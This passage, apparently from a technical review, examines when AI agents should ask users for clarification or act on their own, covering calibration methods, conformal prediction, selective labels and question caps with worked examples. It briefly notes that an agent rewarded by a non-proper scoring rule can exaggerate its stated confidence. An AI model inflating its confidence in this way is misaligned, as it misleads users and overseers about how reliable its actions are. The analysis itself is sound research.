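It also assumes that the agent simply adopts the answer. Hossain and colleagues point out that an agent could combine the answer with its own beliefs, and that this might make more questions worthwhile. It can't do so when there are only two possibilities and the user is equally likely to err whichever is true, because the agent then does best by following whoever is more reliable, itself or the user.

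When there are three possibilities, combining the user's answer with the agent's own estimate can help. Suppose the agent gives this Thursday a probability of 60%, next Thursday 30% and the Thursday after that 10%. The user is also right 60% of the time, and when wrong is equally likely to name either of the other days. By the simple formula, the agent should never ask, because the user is no more reliable than its own best guess. But if the user says "next Thursday", that becomes the most likely day. If they name the last one, this Thursday is still the most likely. By combining the two, the agent is right 66% of the time instead of 60%, so if a mistake wastes 20 minutes, the user's answer saves 1.2 minutes on average.

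The theorem doesn't show how often real users are wrong. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that in their setting the user's answer is close to being right by definition, since the user's confirmation is part of what makes a change count as genuine. Their system doesn't use the formula. It asks when its probabilities are spread widely enough across the possible responses, and they set the cutoff to allow at most one question in twelve interactions.

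The formula is least suitable for irreversible actions, because it assigns the same loss to a wrong "no" as to a wrong "yes". Suppose a wrong command would delete a database, at a loss of 40 hours (2,400 minutes). The agent is 99.5% sure of the command, and the user's answers are right 99% of the time. The threshold is about 0.989, so under the formula the agent should act alone, with an expected loss of 12 minutes. But the agent could run the command only if the user also approves it. A wrong command would then run only if both were mistaken, which happens once in 20,000 times if their errors are independent. The expected loss falls to about 0.12 minutes, plus 2 minutes for the question and a little for wrong refusals, so the agent should ask even though the user is less reliable than it is.

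## Correcting the confidence estimate

When users answer late or wrongly, the agent's estimate of its own chance of success matters more. A developer can improve that estimate without changing the model by comparing the confidence the agent stated on past tasks with the outcomes.

### Rescaling stated confidences

Suppose an agent has handled 500 requests and stated one of five confidences for each. The developer knows which requests it got right.

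| Stated confidence | Right, out of 100 | Corrected by isotonic regression | Corrected by Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.96 | 82 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 0.92 | 86 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 71 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The simplest correction replaces each stated confidence with the observed success rate, so 0.99 becomes 0.94. But then 0.96 becomes 0.82 and 0.92 becomes 0.86, which reverses their order, probably by chance. Isotonic regression assumes that the success rate never falls as stated confidence rises, and it merges neighbouring rows that break this rule. Here it combines the 82 and 86 successes into 168 out of 200 requests and gives both rows 0.84.

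Platt scaling instead fits a smooth curve with two constants. A common version is

log-odds of corrected confidence = a · (log-odds of stated confidence) + b

where the log-odds of p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The best fit to the table has a = 0.58 and b = 0.04. Because it estimates only two numbers, Platt scaling needs fewer past cases, while isotonic regression can follow a curve of any rising shape.

With a threshold of 0.9, the uncorrected agent acts on the top three rows and gets 38 requests wrong. Repairing these takes 760 minutes and asking about the other 200 requests takes 400, for a total of 1,160 minutes. Always asking would take 1,000. After either correction, the agent acts only on the requests where its stated confidence was 0.99, and the total falls to 920.

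The developer could get the same result by leaving the confidences alone and raising the threshold to, say, 0.98. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the two repairs are equivalent if the success rate never falls as stated confidence rises. But moving the threshold takes just as much data, and the developer has to work out a new threshold for every ratio of K to L.

The corrected figures are also only estimates. With 94 successes in 100, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.88 to 0.97, so it isn't yet clear that the agent should act even when its stated confidence is 0.99. High thresholds are much harder to check. The threshold for the command that might delete a database was 99.92%, and the developer would need about 3,700 successes in a row to be reasonably sure that the agent's success rate was above it.

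Rescaling can't help an agent choose which requests to ask about if its confidence doesn't separate successes from failures. Suppose an agent states 0.95 for half its requests and 0.75 for the other half, but is right on 80% of both. Rescaling turns both figures into 0.8 and reduces the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.10 to zero. The agent then asks about every request. This is an improvement, because acting on a 0.95 request lost the user an expected 4 minutes and a question takes only 2. But the developer could have got the same policy by ignoring the agent's confidence and making it always ask.

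Fitting a separate curve for each kind of request, such as bookings, emails and file changes, can also reduce grouping loss, because it uses information missing from the stated confidence. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that multicalibration, which calibrates within many groups at once, led to better decisions than ordinary recalibration and was an alternative to fine-tuning the model that takes less compute.

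### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Training can improve discrimination as well as calibration, because the model can learn what tends to precede a failure. This requires a reward that is highest when the model states the true probability. Scoring rules with this property are called proper, and the Brier score is the usual choice.

Suppose the true chance of success is p and the model states q. The penalty is (1 − q)² after a success and q² after a failure, so the expected penalty is

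p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

If a model states a confidence of q and the true chance is p, the expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest only when q = p. At a true chance of 0.7, stating 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, and stating 0.95 has one of 0.27. The absolute difference between q and the outcome doesn't work as a penalty, because at a true chance of 0.7 its expected value is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest when the model states a confidence of 1.

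Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier penalty from this reward:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong

With an honest q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so an answer more likely to be right always earns more. A model therefore can't gain by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which avoids any penalty but earns zero. This doesn't hold for every proper scoring rule. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an honest answer with an even chance of being right earns an expected 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the zero for a deliberate mistake.

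Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HotpotQA questions after removing one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of them. They tested it on new HotpotQA questions and six other question sets.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
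| The same, with a second model trained to judge the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The first model's ECE of 0.37 equals its error rate, so it must have assigned nearly 100% confidence to almost every answer. It could have reduced its ECE to about zero by assigning 63% confidence every time. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is better evidence that the calibration reward helped it distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Asking the first model to reason about its uncertainty, without the new reward, only reduced its ECE to 0.34.

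On unfamiliar questions, the trained model still had an ECE of 0.21. If its confidence exceeded its accuracy by that much when it stated 0.95, the agent would be right 74% of the time and lose 3.2 minutes per action compared with asking. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. But its AUROC hardly fell on the new questions, so a developer with some labelled examples from the new setting could probably remove much of the remaining calibration error by rescaling the model's confidence.

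### Training an agent on the outcome of the whole task

Damani and colleagues scored single answers, while Hathidara's *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* applied the Brier score to every step of a long task. The agent, also built on Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each of ALFWorld's simulated household chores six times. At every step it stated the probability that it would complete the chore, and its reward depended on how close that probability was to the outcome.

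Four versions of the training reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) over all steps from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. The agent completed about the same share of its attempts at the chores, 19% to 20% compared with 20% before training.

Much of the improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Failed attempts run for many more steps than successful ones, so only 5.7% of all steps came from successful attempts. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have had an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054, and the four trained versions had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054. When only the first three steps of each attempt are counted, about 20% of steps came from successful attempts. On those early steps, the trained versions' Brier scores were roughly 2% to 15% better than a constant guess's.

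The agent did get better at ranking, because it recognised hard chores sooner. In the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. When Hathidara compared only attempts at the same chore, however, AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no significant improvement in any version. These comparisons include only 7 to 13 chores with mixed results both before and after training, so they could easily miss a modest gain.

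The training method partly explains why this was hard. When all six attempts at a chore fail, the reward pushes confidence down at every step of all six, so the agent learns that the chore is difficult. It can learn what a failing attempt looks like only from chores with both successes and failures. In a second environment, TextWorld, the agent did learn to tell good attempts from bad ones in the first few steps, though the advantage disappeared over the full episode.

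After training, the agent succeeded only 56% to 66% of the time from the tenth of early steps where it was most confident, up from 49%. That could help a user decide which chores to hand over. But if the threshold for acting without asking is 0.9, the agent should still ask every time.

Hathidara also trained an agent on recorded shopping tasks with six different reward formulas, including the plain distance, which isn't proper. All six gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 without a calibration reward. These results don't show that the plain distance is safe to use, because an agent can exaggerate its confidence and still have a high AUROC.

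### KnowNo: asking when more than one option survives

A robot that hears "place the bowl in the microwave" should ask which bowl if there is a plastic one and a metal one on the counter. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed a method called KnowNo that decides when to ask by using conformal prediction. This statistical technique finds a cut-off that works even if the model's probabilities are wrong. It has these steps:

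1. A language model proposes four possible actions, labelled A to D. The program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses among the letters, and the program uses its probability for each letter as that option's score.
3. Beforehand, a person labels the correct option in N example scenarios. For each example, the program calculates 1 minus the score of the correct option, which is high when the model did badly.
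4. For a permitted failure rate ε, it sorts these N numbers from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call this number q̂.
5. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − q̂. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the user to choose.

For example, with 400 labelled scenarios and ε = 0.15, the program takes the 341st number. If that number is 0.88, the cut-off is 0.12. A robot that assigns a confidence of 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal bowl keeps both options and asks. If it assigns them 0.93 and 0.04, it uses the plastic bowl without asking.

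If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its number is equally likely to land in any of the 401 positions in the combined list. The probability that it is no higher than q̂, which means the correct option survives, is therefore at least 341/401, or 85%. This holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate, but a poor model leads to a low cut-off, more surviving options and more questions. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot asked in 67% of scenarios with the PaLM-2L model and would have asked in 86% with GPT-3.5, at the same planning success rate of 87%.

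For tasks with several steps, the program gives each example plan the lowest score that any of its correct steps received, then calibrates on whole plans so that the guarantee covers the complete plan. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food with a target success rate of 75%. It completed 74% of the tasks, but it asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. Without help, it completed 38% of the tasks.

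### What the guarantee covers

Conformal prediction guarantees that

P(the correct option survives) ≥ 1 − ε

on average over both the 400 examples and the new scenario. An unlucky set of examples can give a cut-off that is too strict for every later scenario. Ren and colleagues therefore use a stronger version, which holds for 99% of the possible example sets. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, this means calibrating for about 89%.

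Even the stronger version is an average over all scenarios, including those in which the robot asks. Suppose a robot faces 100 scenarios, asks in 60 and acts alone in 40. At ε = 0.15, it may fail in 15. If the user's answers prevent any failures in the 60, all 15 are among the 40 in which it acts alone, and it is right in only 62.5% of those. With a threshold of 0.9, that figure has to be above 90%. To be sure of that, the developer would have to set ε at 0.04. The robot would then ask more often and act alone less often, so ε might have to be lower still.

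The average can also hide differences between users or kinds of request. A robot that is right in 95% of clear scenarios and 55% of ambiguous ones meets an 85% target if a quarter of its scenarios are ambiguous.

The guarantee covers the choice of action but not its execution. In the kitchen test, the robot chose correctly 87% of the time but completed only about three-quarters of the tasks. The guarantee also assumes that users always answer correctly. If users answered wrongly in 5% of the scenarios where the kitchen robot asked, it would fail in about 3 more of every 100 scenarios.

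### When new requests differ from the examples

The argument about the 401 positions fails if the new scenario comes from a different source. Suppose a developer sets the cut-off at 0.12 using tidy kitchens, then sells the robot to people with cluttered ones. If the model gives the correct option a confidence below 0.12 in 30% of the new scenarios, the robot discards the correct option in those scenarios. If the model is confidently wrong, the robot may even ask less often than before, so a low rate of questions doesn't show that the cut-off still works.

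A calibrated confidence estimate can become wrong even if the requests stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets. After calibration, it changed only their temperature (how randomly a model picks its words) and quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory). The scores shifted, and tests that used the original settings substantially overstated how reliable the models would be in use. A company that calibrates an agent and then switches to a cheaper version of the same model should calibrate again.

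Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, adapt the method to agents that operate a phone. One model gives each proposed tap, swipe or typed entry a risk score. The phone carries out the action if the score is at or below a threshold, and otherwise passes it to a second model, which can ask the user to confirm, tell the agent to think again or stop the task. Given n labelled actions, the threshold is the highest value for which

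(harmful actions at or below the threshold + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the share of harm the user will accept. With 999 labelled actions and α = 0.01, the threshold can let through at most nine harmful ones. With fewer than 99, no threshold satisfies the formula, so the phone can't carry out anything by itself.

With α = 0.01, Feng and colleagues' formula limits harmful autonomous actions to 1% of all proposed actions, although they describe it as ensuring that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, on average. If the phone carries out only a fifth of the proposals, up to 5% of the actions it carries out could be harmful.

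They weight the labelled actions to account for changes in use. If a banking app accounts for 2% of the labelled actions but 10% of a user's real actions, each labelled banking action counts five times. This corrects for a different mix of apps, but not for a redesign of the banking app that makes the old labels misleading.

Other work tries to reduce the number of questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, fine-tune a robot's language model with a penalty that applies when a rival action survives the cut-off alongside the correct one. This trains the model to separate the two at the cut-off. They found that it led to fewer requests for help than other fine-tuning methods and also worked in hardware experiments with tasks unlike those used for fine-tuning and calibration. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) uses a conformal cut-off to decide when a group of models that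 have debated a question should refer it to a person. It warns that the method does not guarantee safety for any single case or subgroup, and recommends monitoring for changes in the cases.

### Silent actions leave no labels

All these corrections need past cases with known outcomes. An agent gets such a case whenever it asks, because the user's answer shows whether its best guess was right, but it may never find out if it acts without asking.

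Suppose an agent states 0.95 confidence for a certain kind of booking but is right only 70% of the time. Out of 100 bookings, 30 are wrong, but users report only one mistake in five and fix the rest themselves, so 94 bookings are logged as successes. A developer who uses this log to correct the agent's confidence lowers it only to 0.94. That is still above the 0.9 threshold for acting without asking, so the agent keeps booking without asking, and each booking loses the user an average of 4 minutes more than a question would.

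An underconfident agent corrects itself much more easily than an overconfident one. If it states a confidence of 0.85 but is right 97% of the time, it asks, and it soon learns from the answers that its first guess is nearly always right. Learning therefore tends to eliminate needless questions but not unjustified silent actions.

Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, which *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) defines as the lack of observed outcomes under one of the possible decisions. A bank, for example, learns whether people repay the loans it grants but not whether they would have repaid the loans it refused. Learning theory has a related problem called apple tasting, where a learner can find out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. In the version in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), a learner labels each item 0 or 1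 and gets no feedback when it chooses 0. An ask-or-act agent similarly gets no feedback when it decides that it doesn't need to ask.

One remedy is to ask occasionally even when the agent is confident. Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, tested this on a program that labels words in text. The program has a cheap source of labels, such as a dictionary, and can also ask an expert. It learns to predict when the expert would disagree with the cheap label and asks only then. If it wrongly predicts agreement, it never discovers the mistake. Brantley and colleagues therefore had it override such predictions at random, with a probability of about

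√((m + 1)/t)

where m is the number of wrong predictions found so far and t is the number of cases checked. With three mistakes in 100 cases, the probability is 0.2, and with three in 10,000 it is 0.02. Without these extra questions, the program learned faster but ended up substantially less accurate on two of three tasks. On the third, they made little difference. The expert was simulated, so its answers were always right and it never got tired of questions.

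A few extra questions would be well worth the booking agent's user's time, because at the agent's true accuracy of 70%, each saves an average of 4 minutes. Each would waste 1 minute on average if the agent's confidence of 0.95 were accurate. After 20 questions, the agent would have found about six mistakes instead of the one it expected. It should ask most of these questions early. If it asked about only one booking in 20, it would need 400 bookings to collect the same evidence, and nearly all of them would go ahead unchecked.

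A developer can also have people review a random sample of finished tasks. This doesn't interrupt the user, but the mistakes it finds have already been made. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) sets out the requirements for such audits: reviewers must label the tasks correctly, and every task must have a known, nonzero chance of selection. The developer can then review a larger share of the risky tasks and weight the results to correct for it. If the developer reviews 20% of file deletions and 1% of calendar entries, each reviewed deletion counts as 5 deletions and each reviewed entry as 100 entries. Adding more language models as judges can't replace human labels unless the developer makes assumptions about the models' errors, for example that they are independent.

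Conformal methods can have a similar gap in their data. If the cut-off excludes the correct option, the user may not be able to identify it, as when a search program leaves the right document off its list. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, developed an algorithm that adjusts the cut-off as it goes, using only the cases where the correct option was on the list. Its average loss approaches that of the best fixed cut-off if the cases all come from the same source. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) extends this method to cases whose source changes over time.

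### Learning when mistakes are irreversible

Some mistakes are acceptable while the booking agent learns, but not while an agent that can delete a database does. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that learns only by asking a mentor what to do. The paper multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, because a single disaster can't be undone. If each action has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of avoiding it across 1,000 actions is only about 37%.

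They first show that, in the worst case, any agent that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could have avoided it. An agent has no general way to learn whether an unfamiliar action is safe except by trying it or asking.

This is true even though Plaut and colleagues assume that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as asking again, with a risk that grows at most in proportion to the difference between the two situations. But if the mentor's behaviour also follows a pattern simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes, they give an algorithm whose rate of asking falls to zero over time, while its extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor also falls to zero. In a follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent likewise acts when its situation is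 close to one it has asked about before, and otherwise asks.

This approach relies on the agent's sense of which situations are alike rather than on its stated confidence. That avoids the usual problem with overconfidence, but the agent can still wrongly treat two situations as alike. For example, "Clean up old branches" can mean deleting a few local copies of some code in one project and everyone's shared copies in another. If the agent learned from the first project that it didn't need to ask, and treats the second request as similar, it will delete the shared copies without asking.

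## The full rule in tests, and simpler rules that compete with it

The full ask-or-act rule uses a value-of-information formula, which needs many estimates besides the agent's chance of success. A language model can produce most of them when prompted, and three groups of researchers have tested whether the resulting decisions are better than those made with much simpler rules.

### Twenty questions at a price

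The program that Dong and colleagues built takes these steps at each turn:

1. The model assigns a probability to each item on a list of possibilities, such as 15 diseases.
2. It writes a few candidate questions with a fixed set of answers, typically five yes-or-no questions.
3. For each question and each disease, it predicts how a patient with that disease would answer.
4. The program adds each possible answer to the conversation in turn, and the model estimates the probabilities again.
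5. From these estimates, the program works out each question's value minus its price, and asks the best one or acts if none is worth asking.

Suppose the model gives appendicitis a probability of 50%, gastritis 30% and a kidney stone 20%, and a right diagnosis is worth 10 and a wrong one 0. Acting now means guessing appendicitis, which is worth 5 on average. The model could instead ask a question that all patients with appendicitis, and no others, would answer with yes. After a yes, the diagnosis is certain and worth 10. After a no, gastritis has a probability of 60%, so the best guess is worth 6. The two answers are equally likely, so the average is 8, which is 3 more than acting now, before subtracting the burden of asking.

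Dong and colleagues tested the program on two guessing games. In one, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1; in the other, one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10. The simpler rules asked a fixed number of questions, or kept asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. The table compares the program with the simple rule and setting that scored best at each penalty per question. This favors the simple rules, because the best one was picked after seeing the results. The model is Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the scores are consistent with a total over ten animal games and one diagnosis.

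| Price of a question | Best simple rule | Its score | Value-of-information rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Act at 90% confidence | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Act at 90% confidence | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Act at 50% confidence | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The value-of-information rule performed best at the three lowest penalties for asking, without tuning. It did worse than a 50% threshold at a penalty of 0.10, and worse than an agent that never asked at 0.20.

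The value-of-information rule does better at low prices partly because it takes the stakes into account. In one diagnosis at a price of 0.05, a rule that stops at a 90% confidence threshold would have settled on the wrong disease after nine questions. The value-of-information rule asked four more questions and changed its diagnosis. In an animal game at the same price, it correctly guessed an alpaca after eight questions, at 55% confidence, while the threshold rule would have gone on to question 17.

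The results with GPT-4.1 were less consistent. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the rule scored 14.14 and the best confidence threshold scored 11.49, but always asking 20 questions per animal and 10 per diagnosis scored 14.40. Raising the penalty to 0.05 reduced the rule's average number of questions per animal only from 11.8 to 11.5. On a shopping task with that higher penalty, the rule scored 0.52 and never asking scored 0.54.

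### Why the rule kept asking

The rule can't do worse on average than never asking if its estimates are accurate. So either the negative score at 0.20 was chance, or the model overestimated the value of the answers.

Dong and colleagues' calibration analysis may explain this, although they don't make the connection themselves. They checked how often the model's top guess was right at each level of probability, and found it reasonably calibrated for animals but less so for diseases. The reward for a right diagnosis is 10, so if the model overestimates by 2 percentage points how much an answer will raise its chance of being right, it overvalues the question by 0.2. That is enough to make asking seem worthwhile even at the highest cost.

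But the agent probably lost most on the animal games, not the diagnoses. When each question took 0.05 off the reward, Gemini asked about seven questions per diagnosis and was right half the time. At 0.20 per question, the same performance would still earn 5 − 1.4 = 3.6. In the animal games, it takes about seven perfect yes-or-no questions to single out one animal in 100. At 0.20 each, they would take 1.4 off a reward of 1, so the agent should guess immediately. If the diagnoses did go that well, the agent must have lost about 4.6 on the ten animal games, or more than two questions' worth on each.

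This suggests that a model can be reasonably calibrated about its top guess and still overestimate how much an answer will help. In the animal game above, the model had 5% confidence in its best guess after one question, but it valued another question at 0.26. A yes-or-no question can at most double the expected chance of a right guess, because each of the two answers leads to one guess and no animal had a probability above 5% beforehand. So the question was worth at most 0.05, or 0.10 if "maybe" is also a possible answer. The two estimates may come from separate prompts, in which case the model's responses were inconsistent. Choosing the highest of five estimates also adds some upward bias, known as the optimizer's curse.

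The overestimates may even have helped when the penalty per question was low. If all 100 animals are equally likely, the first question raises the chance of a right guess from 1% to 2%, so it is worth 0.01. Because the rule values one question at a time, an agent with accurate estimates would never start asking, even at a penalty of 0.01, although seven questions would win the game for a total penalty of 0.07. The overestimates seem to have roughly offset this flaw in the rule at low penalties, but at high penalties they led the agent to ask questions it should have skipped.

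### A second test, with almost free questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a similar program, called REVOIR, in which the model writes its own list of what the user might want. They tested it on cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen, where the user has unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied about 50% of the preferences, nearly as many as an agent that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, it satisfied 56% to 59%. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

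These results are better than Dong and colleagues', but the test was also easier in one respect. Each question reduced the score by only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1. REVOIR still had to recognise when answers would no longer change its plan, but it was never tested with penalties as large as those at which the other program lost.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues varied the penalty for asking in tests on ambiguous factual questions, and REVOIR did better than the other methods at most penalties. However, they chose each method's best setting for each penalty after the tests, so the comparison doesn't show that the rule finds the right setting by itself. An ordinary agent that reasoned in words before deciding did nearly as well. With Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR scored 0.544 for correctness and asked 3.95 questions on average, while the ordinary agent scored 0.541 and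 asked 3.80.

The researchers tested REVOIR with an inaccurate model of the user. They made the simulated user brush off a fifth of the questions with replies like "I don't remember exactly", which the model did not allow for. REVOIR still gave the most correct answers when each agent had only one chance to answer.

### A measure of the user's attention

The prices in both tests were numbers that the researchers chose. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tried to base the price on the question itself:

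attention cost = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Here r is how easy the question is to read, from 0 to 20, and v is how useful its answer is likely to be, from 0 to 10. A language model scores both and gives a high v only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task depends on it and the user can supply it. A clear and useful question with r = 16 and v = 8 has a cost of 1.4. If an agent asks a customer with only one order which order they mean, r might be 18 and v might be 1, for a cost of 2.0.

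Two people compared 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Leaving out ties, they judged the conversation with the higher attention cost to be more tiring 75% of the time. The usefulness score alone predicted their choice 73.6% of the time, while the number of words in the questions predicted it 56.7% of the time, not much better than chance. Unnecessary questions therefore seem to tire people more than long ones.

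In a separate check, the judging model agreed with human annotators about which of two questions was more useful, or whether they were about equal, in 90% of comparisons. The annotators agreed with each other in 87.5%. But the people in these studies read transcripts of conversations they had not taken part in. The measure also only ranks conversations, so a cost of 2 doesn't mean twice the lost time of a cost of 1.

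### Capping the number of questions

Zhang and colleagues then compared ways of limiting questions. They tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6, on 382 customer-service and shopping tasks. A simulated user revealed details only when asked. One method capped the agent at one, two or three questions per task, then told it to proceed using its best judgement. Identity checks and confirmations that the company's rules required did not count towards the cap.

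Another method, a gate adapted from Dong and colleagues' rule, allowed a question only if its estimated value was high enough. All figures in the table are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Policy | Task reward | Attention cost | Usefulness of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 49.4 | 29.5 | 63.5 |
| Instruction to ask sparingly | 47.0 | 24.9 | 65.7 |
| Value-of-information gate | 47.4 | 30.7 | 58.6 |
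| Cap, average of one to three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 | 69.4 |
| The same caps, with each question checked against earlier answers | 43.9 | 12.0 | 71.7 |

The gate slightly raised the attention cost and lowered the reward. The caps cut the attention cost by more than half on average. How much reward they kept depends on the comparison, because agents that never asked already earned about 35 points, which was most of the total.

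| Cap per task | Attention cost saved | Share of total reward kept | Share of the reward added by asking that is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

Whether a cap is worthwhile depends on K and L. The questions that agents asked beyond a cap of three added 1.8 points per unit of attention cost, and a typical question took about 1.5 units, so each added about 2.7 points. If a point is one percentage point of success and a failed task loses the user 20 minutes, each of these questions saved about half a minute, so a user who needs 2 minutes to deal with a question is better off with the cap. Even the questions within the cap added an average of only about 6 points each, so 2-minute questions would save as much time as they take only if a failure lost the user about 35 minutes or more.

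Models varied widely around these averages. On telecom tasks without a cap, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points over never asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. If a failure wastes 20 minutes, each question saved an average of about 12 seconds for GPT-4.1 and about 4 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. A cap of one question would therefore suit GPT-4.1 much better than GPT-6 Astra.

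### Why the gate failed

The gate differed from Dong and colleagues' method in ways that probably hurt it. It measured how much an answer would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation, but not how much a right interpretation was worth. It let a question through if the expected rise exceeded 0.27, whatever the task. It also eventually allowed a rejected question if the agent kept proposing it. The gate didn't check confirmations or suggestions.

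The gate's estimates were also poor. In 3,445 reviews with three GPT models, it rejected only 18% of the proposed questions. Among those it approved, the correlation between estimated value and the judge's usefulness score was zero. Like confidence that doesn't discriminate, these estimates couldn't be fixed by changing the threshold. When Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.50 and enforced every rejection, the average number of questions fell from 3.40 to 1.73, but the agents earned 4.2 points less than capped agents with the same attention cost.

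In another follow-up, Zhang and colleagues combined the original threshold with the caps. The agents asked about as many questions as under the caps alone, but the questions were less useful and the agents earned 4.6 points less at equal attention cost. They note that they tested their own adaptation, so the results don't show how the original method would perform in its original setting.

A cap also has weaknesses, since it treats a fourth question about the colour of a shirt the same as one about deleting an account. In these tests, the required confirmations probably covered some of the more serious actions. Each task had about 3.7 required exchanges, and if each exchange counts as one unit of the user's attention, the savings from the caps shrink to between 17% and 38%.

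A cap also doesn't help an agent that asks too little about the right things. In the shopping tasks, users withheld an average of 7.1 requirements, and agents without a cap learned only 31% of them. Checking each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers made questions more useful, but its effect depended on how the simulated user behaved. With GPT-6 Astra and a cap of one question, the check added 11.7 points when users revealed only what the agent asked about, but subtracted 2.5 points when they followed the benchmark's original instructions.

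### Rules that need fewer inputs

The full rule is most likely to fail when the agent has to guess many of the rule's inputs. Other rules replace some of those guesses with data or a developer's decision.

| Rule | What the developer has to supply | What it doesn't take into account |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned threshold | Past outcomes, scored with K and L | Actions with a different K or L |
| Limit on the error rate | An acceptable error rate and past outcomes | K, and differences in L between actions |
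| Cap on questions | The number allowed | Stakes and confidence |
| Policy trained to use stated costs | K for each conversation, and practice conversations | Errors in the stated K |
| Expected information | Probabilities for possible meanings | K and L |

A tuned confidence threshold, like recalibration, can make up for miscalibrated confidence, but it has to change with the penalty for asking. In Dong and colleagues' guessing games, the best threshold was 90% when the penalty was 0.02 and 50% when it was 0.10.

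A limit on the error rate is useful when mistakes and questions are hard to measure in the same units, such as injuries and minutes. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare three goals for a system that can decline to decide:

- Minimise the total loss, given a fixed cost of declining.
- Decide as many cases as possible while keeping the average loss on those cases below a limit.
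- Make the average loss as small as possible while deciding at least a given share of cases.

They prove that the same kind of policy is optimal for all three goals, which is to decide when the expected loss is below a threshold and decline when it is above. At exactly the threshold, the policy may have to choose at random. If all the agent's mistakes are equally bad, this is a confidence threshold. The first goal requires K and L. The other two replace K with a target, but to find the threshold that meets it, the developer has to know how the agent's chances of success are distributed.

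A limit on the average error rate can also permit bad decisions. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of success on each of 80 requests and an 80% chance on each of 20 others, and the developer allows errors in 5% of its actions. If the agent acts on all 100, it makes an expected 4.8 errors, so it meets the limit. But with K = 2 minutes and L = 20 minutes, it should ask about the 20 harder requests, and acting on them instead loses the user an expected 40 extra minutes. Without the 80 easier requests, the same limit would make the agent ask about all 20.

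### Giving the model the price

A developer could also state the price of a question in the prompt and let the model decide. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, found that this didn't work with Gemma 2 9B, a small model, unless they trained it to use the price. The model could answer directly, answer for several possible meanings at once or first ask one question. Its score was

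accuracy − α · (number of questions) − β · (words in the answer)

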